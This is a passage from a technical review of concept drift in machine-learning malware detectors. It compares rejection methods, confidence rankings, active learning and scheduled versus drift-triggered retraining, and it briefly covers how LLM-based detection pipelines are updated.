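| 0.04 | 6 | 0.6 | Benign verdict stands |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.1 | Verdict withheld |
| 0.02 | 9 | 0.9 | Benign verdict stands |

The second file would have passed as benign without the check. If the third file is malware from a family that resembles ordinary software, it still passes, with a high p-value. Within one class, these p-values rank files in the same order as the underlying scores, so a mistake made with high confidence still gets a high p-value. They do, however, put malicious and benign verdicts on separate scales.

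Barbero and colleagues used labelled calibration data to choose the two thresholds, aiming to maximize F1 among accepted verdicts while withholding fewer than 15% of all verdicts. The original Transcend method trains once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. Transcendent can instead set aside one part of the training data for calibration, which took 11.5 hours. Another version divides the data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration and takes a majority vote.

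Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next 48 months. With no verdicts withheld, the average F1 over time (AUT) was 0.48. Using the ten-part version to withhold verdicts raised AUT to 0.95 on the accepted ones, while using Drebin's own probabilities raised it only to 0.53. This is better evidence than the original Transcend study provides, because that study simulated drift by joining two separate collections, which Barbero and colleagues found made drifting apps easier to spot.

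The F1 of accepted verdicts leaves out the work that withheld ones create. In two of Transcendent's three versions, the withheld verdicts had an F1 of 0 in every month. This only means that the system withheld no correct detections of malware, because F1 ignores benign files that a classifier correctly passes. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that all the withheld verdicts would have been wrong, but more than half must have been correct. Transcendent withheld about 26 verdicts a day on average, or some 38,600 over four years, while Kan and colleagues counted about 16,500 errors by Drebin over the same period in a nearly identical collection.

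### Rejection rates and decision rules

The share of withheld verdicts can also signal drift over a whole period, since it rises when files become less typical. Kalný and colleagues compared this signal with one based on how a classifier's rules change when it is retrained. Using the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, they trained a small decision tree on each two-month window. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "flag the file if feature A is above 6 and feature B is below 2".

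Two trees can be compared by how important each feature is to their rules. A feature's score is the sum, across a tree's rules, of the share of each rule's conditions that involve it. Suppose a tree has two rules, the first with one condition on feature A and one on feature B, and the second with two conditions on A and one on feature C. A scores 1/2 + 2/3, B scores 1/2 and C scores 1/3. Dividing each score by the total gives importances of 58%, 25% and 17%. If the importances in one window correlate weakly with those in the previous window, the rules have changed.

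Unlike the other signals, this one needs current labels, because each new tree trains on files whose family is already known. It could still be useful if it predicted the change in accuracy in the following window. Kalný and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the signal and the later change in accuracy follow exactly the same order, −1 if they follow exactly opposite orders, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows averages over the six families, with the best rule-based signal for each task.

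| Classifier's task | Signal | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family or another, two-month windows | Similarity of rules | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| One family or another, two-month windows | Transcendent's rejection rate, single calibration part | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| One family or another, two-month windows | Transcendent's rejection rate, majority vote | −0.08 | 0.66 |
| Malware family or benign, two-month windows | Distance between rules | −0.22 | 0.39 |
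| Malware family or benign, two-week windows | Overlap of the files that the rules cover | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.42 is moderate, and the values for individual families ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. The collection covers about 15 months, so each family has only a few two-month windows. Two unrelated series of six points typically have a rank correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative. The correlation was positive in all six families, which is more convincing than any single figure, although Kalný and colleagues chose the signal from several candidates after seeing the results.

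The averages in the first two rows are also puzzling because both are positive, while the two signals should correlate with accuracy in opposite directions. Accuracy should be steadier when the rules are more similar and should fall when the rejection rate is higher.

The signal was weakest on the most important task, telling malware from benign software. The distance between rules had a correlation of 0.8 for the family wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same distance would have meant opposite things for the two. Kalný and colleagues think the stable features of benign files mask the changes within a family.

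### How well confidence ranks errors

CADE, Transcendent and plain softmax confidence all rank files from most to least doubtful. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, built the AURORA framework to check whether such rankings put the errors near the top. Their main test uses 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each classifier on the 2021 apps, then updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024 and are averaged over five runs.

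They also simulated withholding verdicts. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month over the previous six months. This requires no labels, unlike Barbero and colleagues' method, so the results for Transcendent apply to its p-values but not its original thresholds.

The table gives selected results. Ranking error is the average error rate among accepted verdicts as a system accepts more of them, from most to least confident, minus the same average for a perfect ranking. It is multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The next column gives the percentage of a month's errors that were among the 400 most doubtful apps. Choosing 400 apps at random would have found 11.7%.

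| Classifier | Score used for ranking | Ranking error | Errors in the top 400 | F1, all verdicts | F1, accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Softmax | 4.53 | 30.3% | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepDrebin | Conformal, majority vote | 4.70 | 26.7% | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| Drebin | Distance from the boundary | 5.18 | 29.7% | 30.4% | 23.1% |
| Drebin | Conformal, majority vote | 5.17 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 38.2% |
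| HCC | Softmax | 5.36 | 27.4% | 39.1% | 25.8% |
| HCC | Its own score | 7.12 | 17.2% | 39.1% | 43.2% |
| CADE | Softmax | 7.04 | 21.4% | 38.3% | 2.7% |
| CADE | Distance from known classes | 8.20 | 18.0% | 38.3% | 42.5% |

HCC is a neural network that learns which apps resemble one another, and its own score measures how poorly an app fits with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The two HCC rows have the same verdicts and differ only in ranking, as do the two CADE rows. For both HCC and CADE, softmax ranked more errors near the top than the more complex score did. Conformal p-values did about as well as the simple scores on ranking error and slightly worse on the top 400. Of the 16 combinations in the full study, DeepDrebin with softmax had the lowest ranking error. No score placed more than a third of a month's errors in its top 400.

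The last column reverses the order. Withholding doubtful verdicts lowered F1 for every simple score in the table and raised it for every complex one, because F1 depends on which verdicts a system withholds as well as on how many errors it removes. If a classifier catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms, its F1 is 0.50. Withholding 20 correct detections and 20 misses lowers F1 to 0.40. Withholding the same 20 misses and 20 benign apps that were correctly passed raises it to 0.57. Softmax is often least certain about malware that the classifier only just caught.

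This also helps reconcile the results with those of Barbero and colleagues, who found Drebin's probabilities nearly useless for withholding verdicts. They measured F1 on the accepted verdicts, and conformal p-values also did better on that measure in the newer study. For a team that wants to find errors, the simple scores were at least as good. Such a team does not lose the withheld detections, because an analyst who examines them can confirm that they are malware. The 2.7% for CADE with softmax is an extreme case in which the threshold withheld 23.6% of the apps, about twice the intended share, and in some months left too few verdicts to score.

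The most confident verdicts were sometimes wrong more often than average. Among the 1% of apps closest to CADE's known classes, 16.8% of verdicts were wrong, compared with about 8.1% for randomly chosen apps. CADE assumes that errors lie far from the classes in the training data, but many of these apps looked typical and were misclassified. Analysts who chose apps to review by distance would not have looked at these misclassified apps.

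The rankings also got worse over time for 13 of the 16 combinations. Herzog and colleagues measured the chance that a wrong verdict is scored as more doubtful than a correct one, which is 50% for a useless score. For HCC's own score, this chance fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six. The ranking can get worse while the classifier improves. On an older Android collection, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose steadily while the chance fell from 76% to 46%.

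The best method differed between datasets. Conformal p-values with Drebin had the lowest ranking error of the methods tested on that older collection, while DeepDrebin with softmax did best on another. All the data are Android apps with the same type of features, and the simulation assumed that analysts supply correct labels immediately. Real labels would arrive later and be less reliable, which could affect both the updates and the rankings.

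### Why a change in inputs is not an error

Apart from the comparison of decision rules, every signal here depends only on the features of new files or on scores that a classifier computes from those features. These signals can respond to a change in the input distribution P(x), but an error also depends on the correct label y. If two months have the same input distribution, a fixed detector will behave the same way in both, whatever the correct labels are.

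Drift that raises an alarm can therefore be harmless. Kalný and colleagues note that new compiler versions and library updates change a program's static features. If a large software supplier rebuilt its products with a new compiler, their headers and code layout would change, and the classifier's scores for them might rise from 0.02 to 0.25. The scores would still be below 0.5, so every verdict would remain correct. But a two-sample test on enough files would probably raise an alarm, and with the ten calibration files above, each program's p-value would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The system would withhold all of these correct verdicts.

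A classifier can also fail without any change in the drift measures if attackers imitate legitimate software closely enough. Barbero and colleagues point out that a request to read a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. Suppose 1,000 new messaging apps with nearly identical features appear each month, all harmless until one month when 100 of the 1,000 are spyware that uses the same permissions and functions. P(x) has not changed, so the discrepancy, the outlier ratio and the silhouette do not change either. Each spyware app is as close to the benign class as the app it replaced, and has the same p-value. The classifier misses all 100, and only labels for some of the apps it passed can reveal this.

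### Choosing what to label first

These limits matter less if a team uses the signals to choose which files its experts examine first. In Herzog and colleagues' test, the 400 apps with the lowest softmax confidence from DeepDrebin contained about 2.6 times as many errors as a random 400 would have. DeepDrebin misclassified roughly one in five of those apps, compared with about 8% overall. The advantage over random choice was larger when fewer apps were labeled. With 50 labels a month, the best method found 7.2% of all errors, while random choice would have found about 1.5%.

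As with sampling by score band, the team should keep part of its labelling budget for a random sample of the remaining files, which can include confident misses such as the spyware above. Grouping near-identical files first stops copies of one program from filling the top of the ranking.

The team can plan its work more easily if it takes a fixed number of files from the top of the ranking each day. A fixed threshold can produce far more work than intended when files change. Transcendent withheld more verdicts each year, and in Herzog and colleagues' test even thresholds reset every month often missed the target. If analysts cannot review every withheld file, some can go to a sandbox first.

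Alarms for a whole period can help a team decide when to do extra labelling. After an alarm, the team could examine and label a few dozen of the files that differ most from the reference data. CADE lists the features that contribute most to a file's distance from its nearest class. If these are all compiler settings and the labels show no errors, the team can treat the alarm as harmless and update the reference data. The regular audit is still needed when there is no alarm.

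None of these experiments covers agent pipelines. A team could compare batches of alerts in the same way, but an agent that returns only "escalate" or "dismiss" provides no score for ranking individual alerts. The team could instead run the agent several times on each alert and label the alerts on which the runs disagree. This would miss errors that all runs share, such as those caused by a threat feed that has stopped updating.

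## Scheduled and drift-triggered retraining

Newly labelled files can help a team repair a classifier as well as measure its decline. The team can retrain the classifier on data that includes these files, either at fixed intervals (periodic retraining) or only when a monitored signal crosses a threshold (drift-triggered retraining).

### One retraining cycle

The cycle has the same six steps under either policy:

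1. Choose the training window. A cumulative window keeps every labelled file, while a recent window drops files older than, say, a year.
2. Add the newly labelled files, but keep the latest ones out of training for steps 4 and 5.
3. Train the new version, either from scratch (a cold start) or by continuing from the current version (a warm start).
4. Reset the threshold so that the new version flags only the permitted share of recent benign files.
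5. Run the new and current versions on the same recent window of labelled files, at the same false positive rate.
6. Release the new version if it is better overall and no important group of files has got worse. Otherwise keep the current one.

The threshold has to change because scores from different models are not comparable. For the same target of 0.1%, the 2018 EMBER classifier needed a threshold of 0.871 and the static classifier on BODMAS needed 0.983.

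Setting the threshold on unlabelled files can undo the benefit of retraining. In the running example, a team might take 10,000 recently passed files, assume they are all benign and allow ten flags. After the drift, about 30 of these files are malware. Even if the new version scores all 30 highly, the threshold lets at least 20 of them through again. Experts therefore need to label the highest-scoring files before the team sets the threshold.

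The test files in step 5 are the most recent, so they are also the most useful for training. Once the new version passes, a team can retrain on all the files, but it then releases a version that nobody has tested.

The evidence on training windows is mixed. In *BODMAS*, which introduced the Windows dataset of that name, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues trained one classifier on more than a million EMBER files from 2017 and 2018, and another on only the first month of BODMAS, about 22,300 files. The second had a higher F1 in each of the next twelve months.

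*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) compares training windows on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The table gives accuracy on ordinary apps, averaged over several types of classifier. The static features are an app's permissions and declared actions, and the behavioural features are counts of its calls to the operating system.

| Features and device | One year of data, never updated | All earlier years | Latest three years |
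|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| Static, real phone | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Behavioural, emulator | 74.3% | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Behavioural, real phone | 78.2% | 69.3% | 68.8% |

The cumulative and recent windows differ by less than three points in every row. With behavioural features, both did much worse than a classifier trained on a single year and never retrained. The share of malware in this collection varies from year to year, which makes the accuracies harder to compare, but the result is a good reason to test a retrained classifier before releasing it.

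### The same cycle for an agent pipeline

Operators update an agent pipeline by replacing the instructions, the detection rules, a tool or the language model, preferably one part at a time. They then run the old and new pipelines on the same recent items and compare the verdicts with independent labels to see which pipeline did better. Because an agent can give different verdicts on the same item, each pipeline should classify every item several times.

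The update cycle for detection rules is the most similar to the classifier's retraining cycle. Trident checks new rules against known benign files, so the result depends on the quality of those files. Saul and colleagues had only old benign files for checking the rules they derived from 2026 malware. A company could check new rules against programs that its staff have recently installed.

The rules also have a threshold, the number of rule groups a file must match to count as malicious without a check by Gemini. When any match was enough, the false positive rate reached 3.5% in the worst month. Having Gemini check files that matched a single group reduced this to 1%, and having it check files that matched up to six groups reduced it to 0.5%. New rules change the number of groups, so the team has to set this threshold again too.

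If a vendor withdraws the language model, the operators cannot keep the old version. They can use the successor with either the existing or newly tuned instructions, or send the items to analysts until one of the two successor setups passes the test.

### A few labels every month

Saul and colleagues retrained the static classifier on BODMAS every month, adding a correctly labeled random 1% of the previous month's files. In the comparison with Trident, this raised mean recall from 0.936 to 0.958, so the classifier missed 42 of every 1,000 malicious files instead of 64. F1 rose from 0.966 to 0.978, and there were slightly fewer false alarms. Based on the dataset's file counts, the 1% sample was about 66 files a month, less than a day's work at 80 reviews a day.

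Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues had earlier done the same with the classifier trained on EMBER files. Without updates, its monthly F1 ranged from about 92% to 98%. Updating it with labels for 1% of the new files kept F1 above 97% in every month, and labels for 0.5% kept it at or above 96% in most months. They chose which files to label at random, by how unsure the classifier was, or by how untypical a file was of its class. The three methods gave similar results, though choosing untypical files worked slightly better than choosing at random.

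Random choice probably did so well because malware was common. More than half of the files in the version by Saul and colleagues were malicious, so 66 random files would include about 38 malicious ones. In the running example, where 1% of files are malicious, 66 random files would usually include one malicious file or none. A team in that situation would need to select files by score to get enough malware to learn from.

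Kan and colleagues measured the value of additional labels on a set of Android apps, about 10% of which were malicious. Each month they labelled the apps the classifier was least certain about and retrained it. The table gives the average F1 over the 48 test months (AUT).

| Apps labelled | Labels per month | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 42 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
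| 5% | 209 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 419 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 1,049 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 4,198 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first 42 labels a month brought almost half the improvement of labelling every app, which would take 52 days of reviews each month at 80 a day. Even with every app labelled, F1 was below the random split's score of about 0.85, because apps change between one retraining and the next. The tests assume that correct labels are available at the end of each month.

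### Continuous active learning

Active learning uses a limited labelling budget on the files that should improve the classifier most. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, studied earlier methods that, like CADE, place similar apps close together. They found that when most training apps are benign, these methods tend to place new malware among the benign apps. In one of their tests, about half the apps in a new family, admogo, ended up in or near the benign region.

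Their own network learns three rules about distance:

- Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be no more than a distance m apart.
- Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close together as possible.
- A benign and a malicious app should be at least 2m apart.

Under these rules, malware from an unfamiliar family should at least lie near other malware. To choose apps for labelling, the method pairs each new app with training apps, assumes that the classifier's prediction is right and measures how badly the distances break the rules. For example, if the classifier predicts that an app is benign but the app lies only 0.5m from several malicious ones, the app gets a high score. Analysts label the highest-scoring apps and name the family of any malware.

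One study trained a malware-detection network on apps from 2012 and updated it every month through 2018. A classifier without updates missed 38% of the malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and flagged 0.86% of benign apps, while the new method missed 9% and flagged 0.48%. In one setting, the new method matched earlier methods with an eighth of the labels. It did better partly because it sent analysts samples from the malware family causing the most misses, which the earlier method did not do.

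Chen, Ding and Wagner also found that a warm start worked much better than a cold start for neural networks. They suspect this is because old files far outnumber new ones, so a network trained from scratch gives little weight to the new ones.

The advantage was much smaller on newer apps. In Herzog and colleagues' test, where this network appears as HCC, its F1 was less than one percentage point higher than DeepDrebin's, and both scores were below 40% despite monthly retraining.

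*DRMD* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The program labels each app benign or malicious, and in one version it can also withhold the verdict and request a label. It is rewarded for correct verdicts and penalized for errors, with rewards and penalties about ten times larger for malware than for benign apps, and larger for later apps. The penalty for withholding a verdict that would have been correct is ten times the reward it would have earned, which discourages the program from sending everything to analysts.

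The table compares the version without requests to the best of three conventional classifiers. All of them used Drebin's features and could learn from the same number of uncertain apps each month. The figures are AUT scores for F1, multiplied by 100.

| Labels per month | DRMD, apps from 2015–2018 | Best conventional, 2015–2018 | DRMD, apps from 2022–2023 | Best conventional, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
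| 0 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| 50 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| 100 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| 200 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| 400 | 73.4 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 75.6 |

For every classifier in the table, the first 50 labels a month brought a larger gain than the next 150. The choice of method usually mattered less, but with 400 labels on the older apps, DRMD scored eight points below a conventional classifier. With a smaller set of features, DRMD led in most settings. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

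Letting the program decide how many labels to request can make it perform worse than never updating it. In the strictest setting on the older apps, it requested about three labels a month and scored 53.7, compared with 58.0 for the version that never updated. *DRMD* credits a sliding window of recent apps with large gains. However, adding the window also increased the number of labels the program requested, in one case from 345 to 947 a month, so the effect of the window alone is unclear.

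A classifier can need fewer manual labels if it also learns from some of its own confident verdicts. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that combining this method with active learning reduced manual labelling by up to 90% on Android and Windows files, with results comparable to retraining on all labels. Self-poisoning remains a risk, so a team using this method still needs independent labels to test each new version.

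### Retraining only after an alarm

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three policies in August 2026: never retraining, retraining on every batch of apps, and retraining only when a drift detector raises an alarm. Of their 400 experiments, 80 used no retraining, 80 used periodic retraining, and 240 used one of the three detectors from the previous section. The classifiers only distinguished between malware families.

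Each batch held 50 apps from a single family in time order. A classifier was trained on the first 30 and tested on the other 20 and on apps from a second family. The table gives the results for a neural network, averaged over 20 pairs of families, with moderate settings for each detector.

| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | All |
| Alarm from the MMD test | 93.8% | About 69% |
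| Alarm from the clustering detector | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Alarm from the one-class detector | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |

For a family with 100 batches, the one-class detector would cause about 35 retrainings instead of 100. The other types of classifier also benefited from retraining. The best average without retraining was 84.2%, and the worst with periodic retraining was 93.3%. In an earlier study of the clustering detector, Mishra and Stamp found that drift-triggered retraining was generally within 1% of periodic retraining.

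A small loss of accuracy can still mean many more errors. The error rate was 3.3% with periodic retraining and 5.1% with the one-class detector, an increase of about half. All the apps from the second family were among its oldest, and every test used the same 20. If most errors concerned the family that was changing, its error rate was up to twice these figures.

The comparison also lacks a policy that retrains on every third batch regardless of drift. Such a schedule would save about as many retrainings as the one-class detector. If it were just as accurate, the benefit would come from retraining occasionally, not from the detector's timing.

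The accuracies are also optimistic. For every model, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried 100 settings and kept the one that did best on the test apps, because they had too few apps for a separate tuning set. They describe the results as an upper bound. Labels arrived immediately, and the experiments included no benign apps. The results are reasonable evidence that these detectors react to changes within a family, but weak evidence that a detector could safely decide when to retrain a classifier that separates malware from legitimate software.

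### Schedule or trigger

Retraining on a schedule is simple and limits how long a classifier can go without an update, but it takes the same amount of work in quiet and busy months. Drift-triggered retraining saves work in quiet months, but it is useful only if the trigger reliably fires when performance drops.

In the running example, the drift adds 250 misses a month. The table is based on the assumptions that the drift begins just after a retraining or an audit and that retraining restores the old recall at once.

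| Policy | Average time to retraining | Additional misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain every month | 1 month | 250 |
| Retrain every six months | 6 months | 1,500 |
| Retrain when an audit of 3,000 files finds five misses | About 1.1 months | About 260 |
| Retrain when an audit of 1,000 files finds three misses | About 1.7 months | About 430 |
| Retrain on a label-free alarm that does not react to this drift | Never | 3,000 a year |

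Audits are a reliable trigger for retraining, but they can require more labels than retraining itself. Saul and colleagues improved their classifier with about 66 labels a month, while these audits need 1,000 or 3,000 to show whether an update is necessary. Sampling by score band reduces the number of labels an audit needs.

Triggers are more attractive when each update takes a lot of computing or labor. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues did not retrain classifiers built on SOREL-20M, a collection of nearly 20 million Windows files, because retraining would have taken too much computing. When a team updates an agent's language model, it may have to tune the instructions again.

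A false alarm leads to one unnecessary retraining, and the release check should stop a worse version from replacing the current one. The harm from missed drift, however, grows every month. It is therefore sensible to retrain on a fixed schedule and move the next retraining earlier if an alarm fires. If the detector fails, the schedule still limits the damage. In quiet periods, the team can lengthen the interval as long as audits find few misses.

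Official guidance recommends monitoring but leaves operators to choose their own retraining interval and alarm threshold. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025, treats data drift as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. It recommends monitoring a system's inputs and outputs and updating models with new data. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in production and plan for incidents and changes. A team can show that it does this by keeping records of its audit results and release decisions.

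### When retraining makes a classifier worse

Retraining too early can train the classifier on its own mistakes. In the earlier example, 245 of the 300 files that the classifier missed still had no antivirus detections after a week. A team that labelled every undetected file benign would add those 245 files to the training data as legitimate software.

Since early "malicious" labels are mostly correct, a team could add new malware to the training set at once and wait 90 days before adding benign files. But if all the newest training files are malicious, the classifier can learn to treat signs of newness, such as a recent compiler, as signs of malware, and would then flag new legitimate programs. To avoid this, experts can check a sample of recent benign files so that both classes cover the same months.

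Retraining can also make a classifier forget. *SEED* (2026), a paper on updating malware classifiers with a small labelling budget, describes how learning new features can interfere with what a model has already learned. This matters because malware families persist, change and reappear. The risk is highest when a warm-started network continues training on recent files alone.

A test on the latest window cannot reveal that a retrained classifier has forgotten a malware family if that family is absent from the window. The team can keep some files from each important older family out of training and test every new version on them. Cumulative training reduces forgetting, but an antivirus vendor can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, as Chen, Ding and Wagner note. A vendor that has to discard old files can keep a small sample from each family.

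A new version can also be better overall but worse at catching the threats that matter most. Suppose the current version catches 920 of 1,000 malicious files, including 48 of the 50 ransomware files, and the new one catches 940 but only 35 of the ransomware files. Overall recall rises from 92% to 94%, yet many organisations would not want the new version. Checking recall for each type of malware would reveal the loss.

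Results for small groups vary by chance, however, so an automatic rule that blocked a release after any decline would block almost every release. When results drop for one group, an expert should examine the newly missed files. If the misses share an obvious cause, the team can add similar files to the training data and repeat the cycle. The same applies to benign files, since a new version might start flagging every program from one supplier.

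### Whether behaviour-based rules make retraining unnecessary

Saul and colleagues argue that Trident protects against drift as well as monthly retraining does, without new labels. On BODMAS, Trident did slightly better than the retrained static classifier. At these rates, Trident would produce 36 misses and about 30 false alarms a month in the running example, compared with 42 misses and about 80 false alarms for the retrained classifier.

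The claim is plausible because malicious behaviour changes more slowly than static features, but the comparison does not establish it. As explained earlier, Gemini's training data runs years past the BODMAS test period, and the test on 2026 malware does not measure ageing. The retrained classifier also had a small labelling budget and might have come out ahead with a larger one. Trident's majority vote used the static classifier that was never retrained. Using the retrained one instead might have improved Trident further, in which case monthly retraining would still be worthwhile.

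A sandbox can take five minutes or more per file, so 100,000 files a month would keep about twelve sandboxes running continuously. Saul and colleagues expect a practical system to use other tools for the easy files.

The frozen-pipeline test described earlier could be adapted to test this claim. Gemini would write rules from files that appeared before its cutoff, and the frozen system would classify each month's new malware and new legitimate software from February 2025 onward. For comparison, the researchers would run the static classifier with monthly retraining at several labelling budgets, and Trident with the retrained classifier in its vote.

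The claim would be much stronger if the frozen system kept its recall and low false positive rate for two years and retraining added little. A rising false positive rate would suggest that legitimate programs had adopted behaviour the rules treat as suspicious. Falling recall, with sparse sandbox reports for the missed files, would suggest that malware was hiding from the sandbox, so new rules based on the same reports would not help much.
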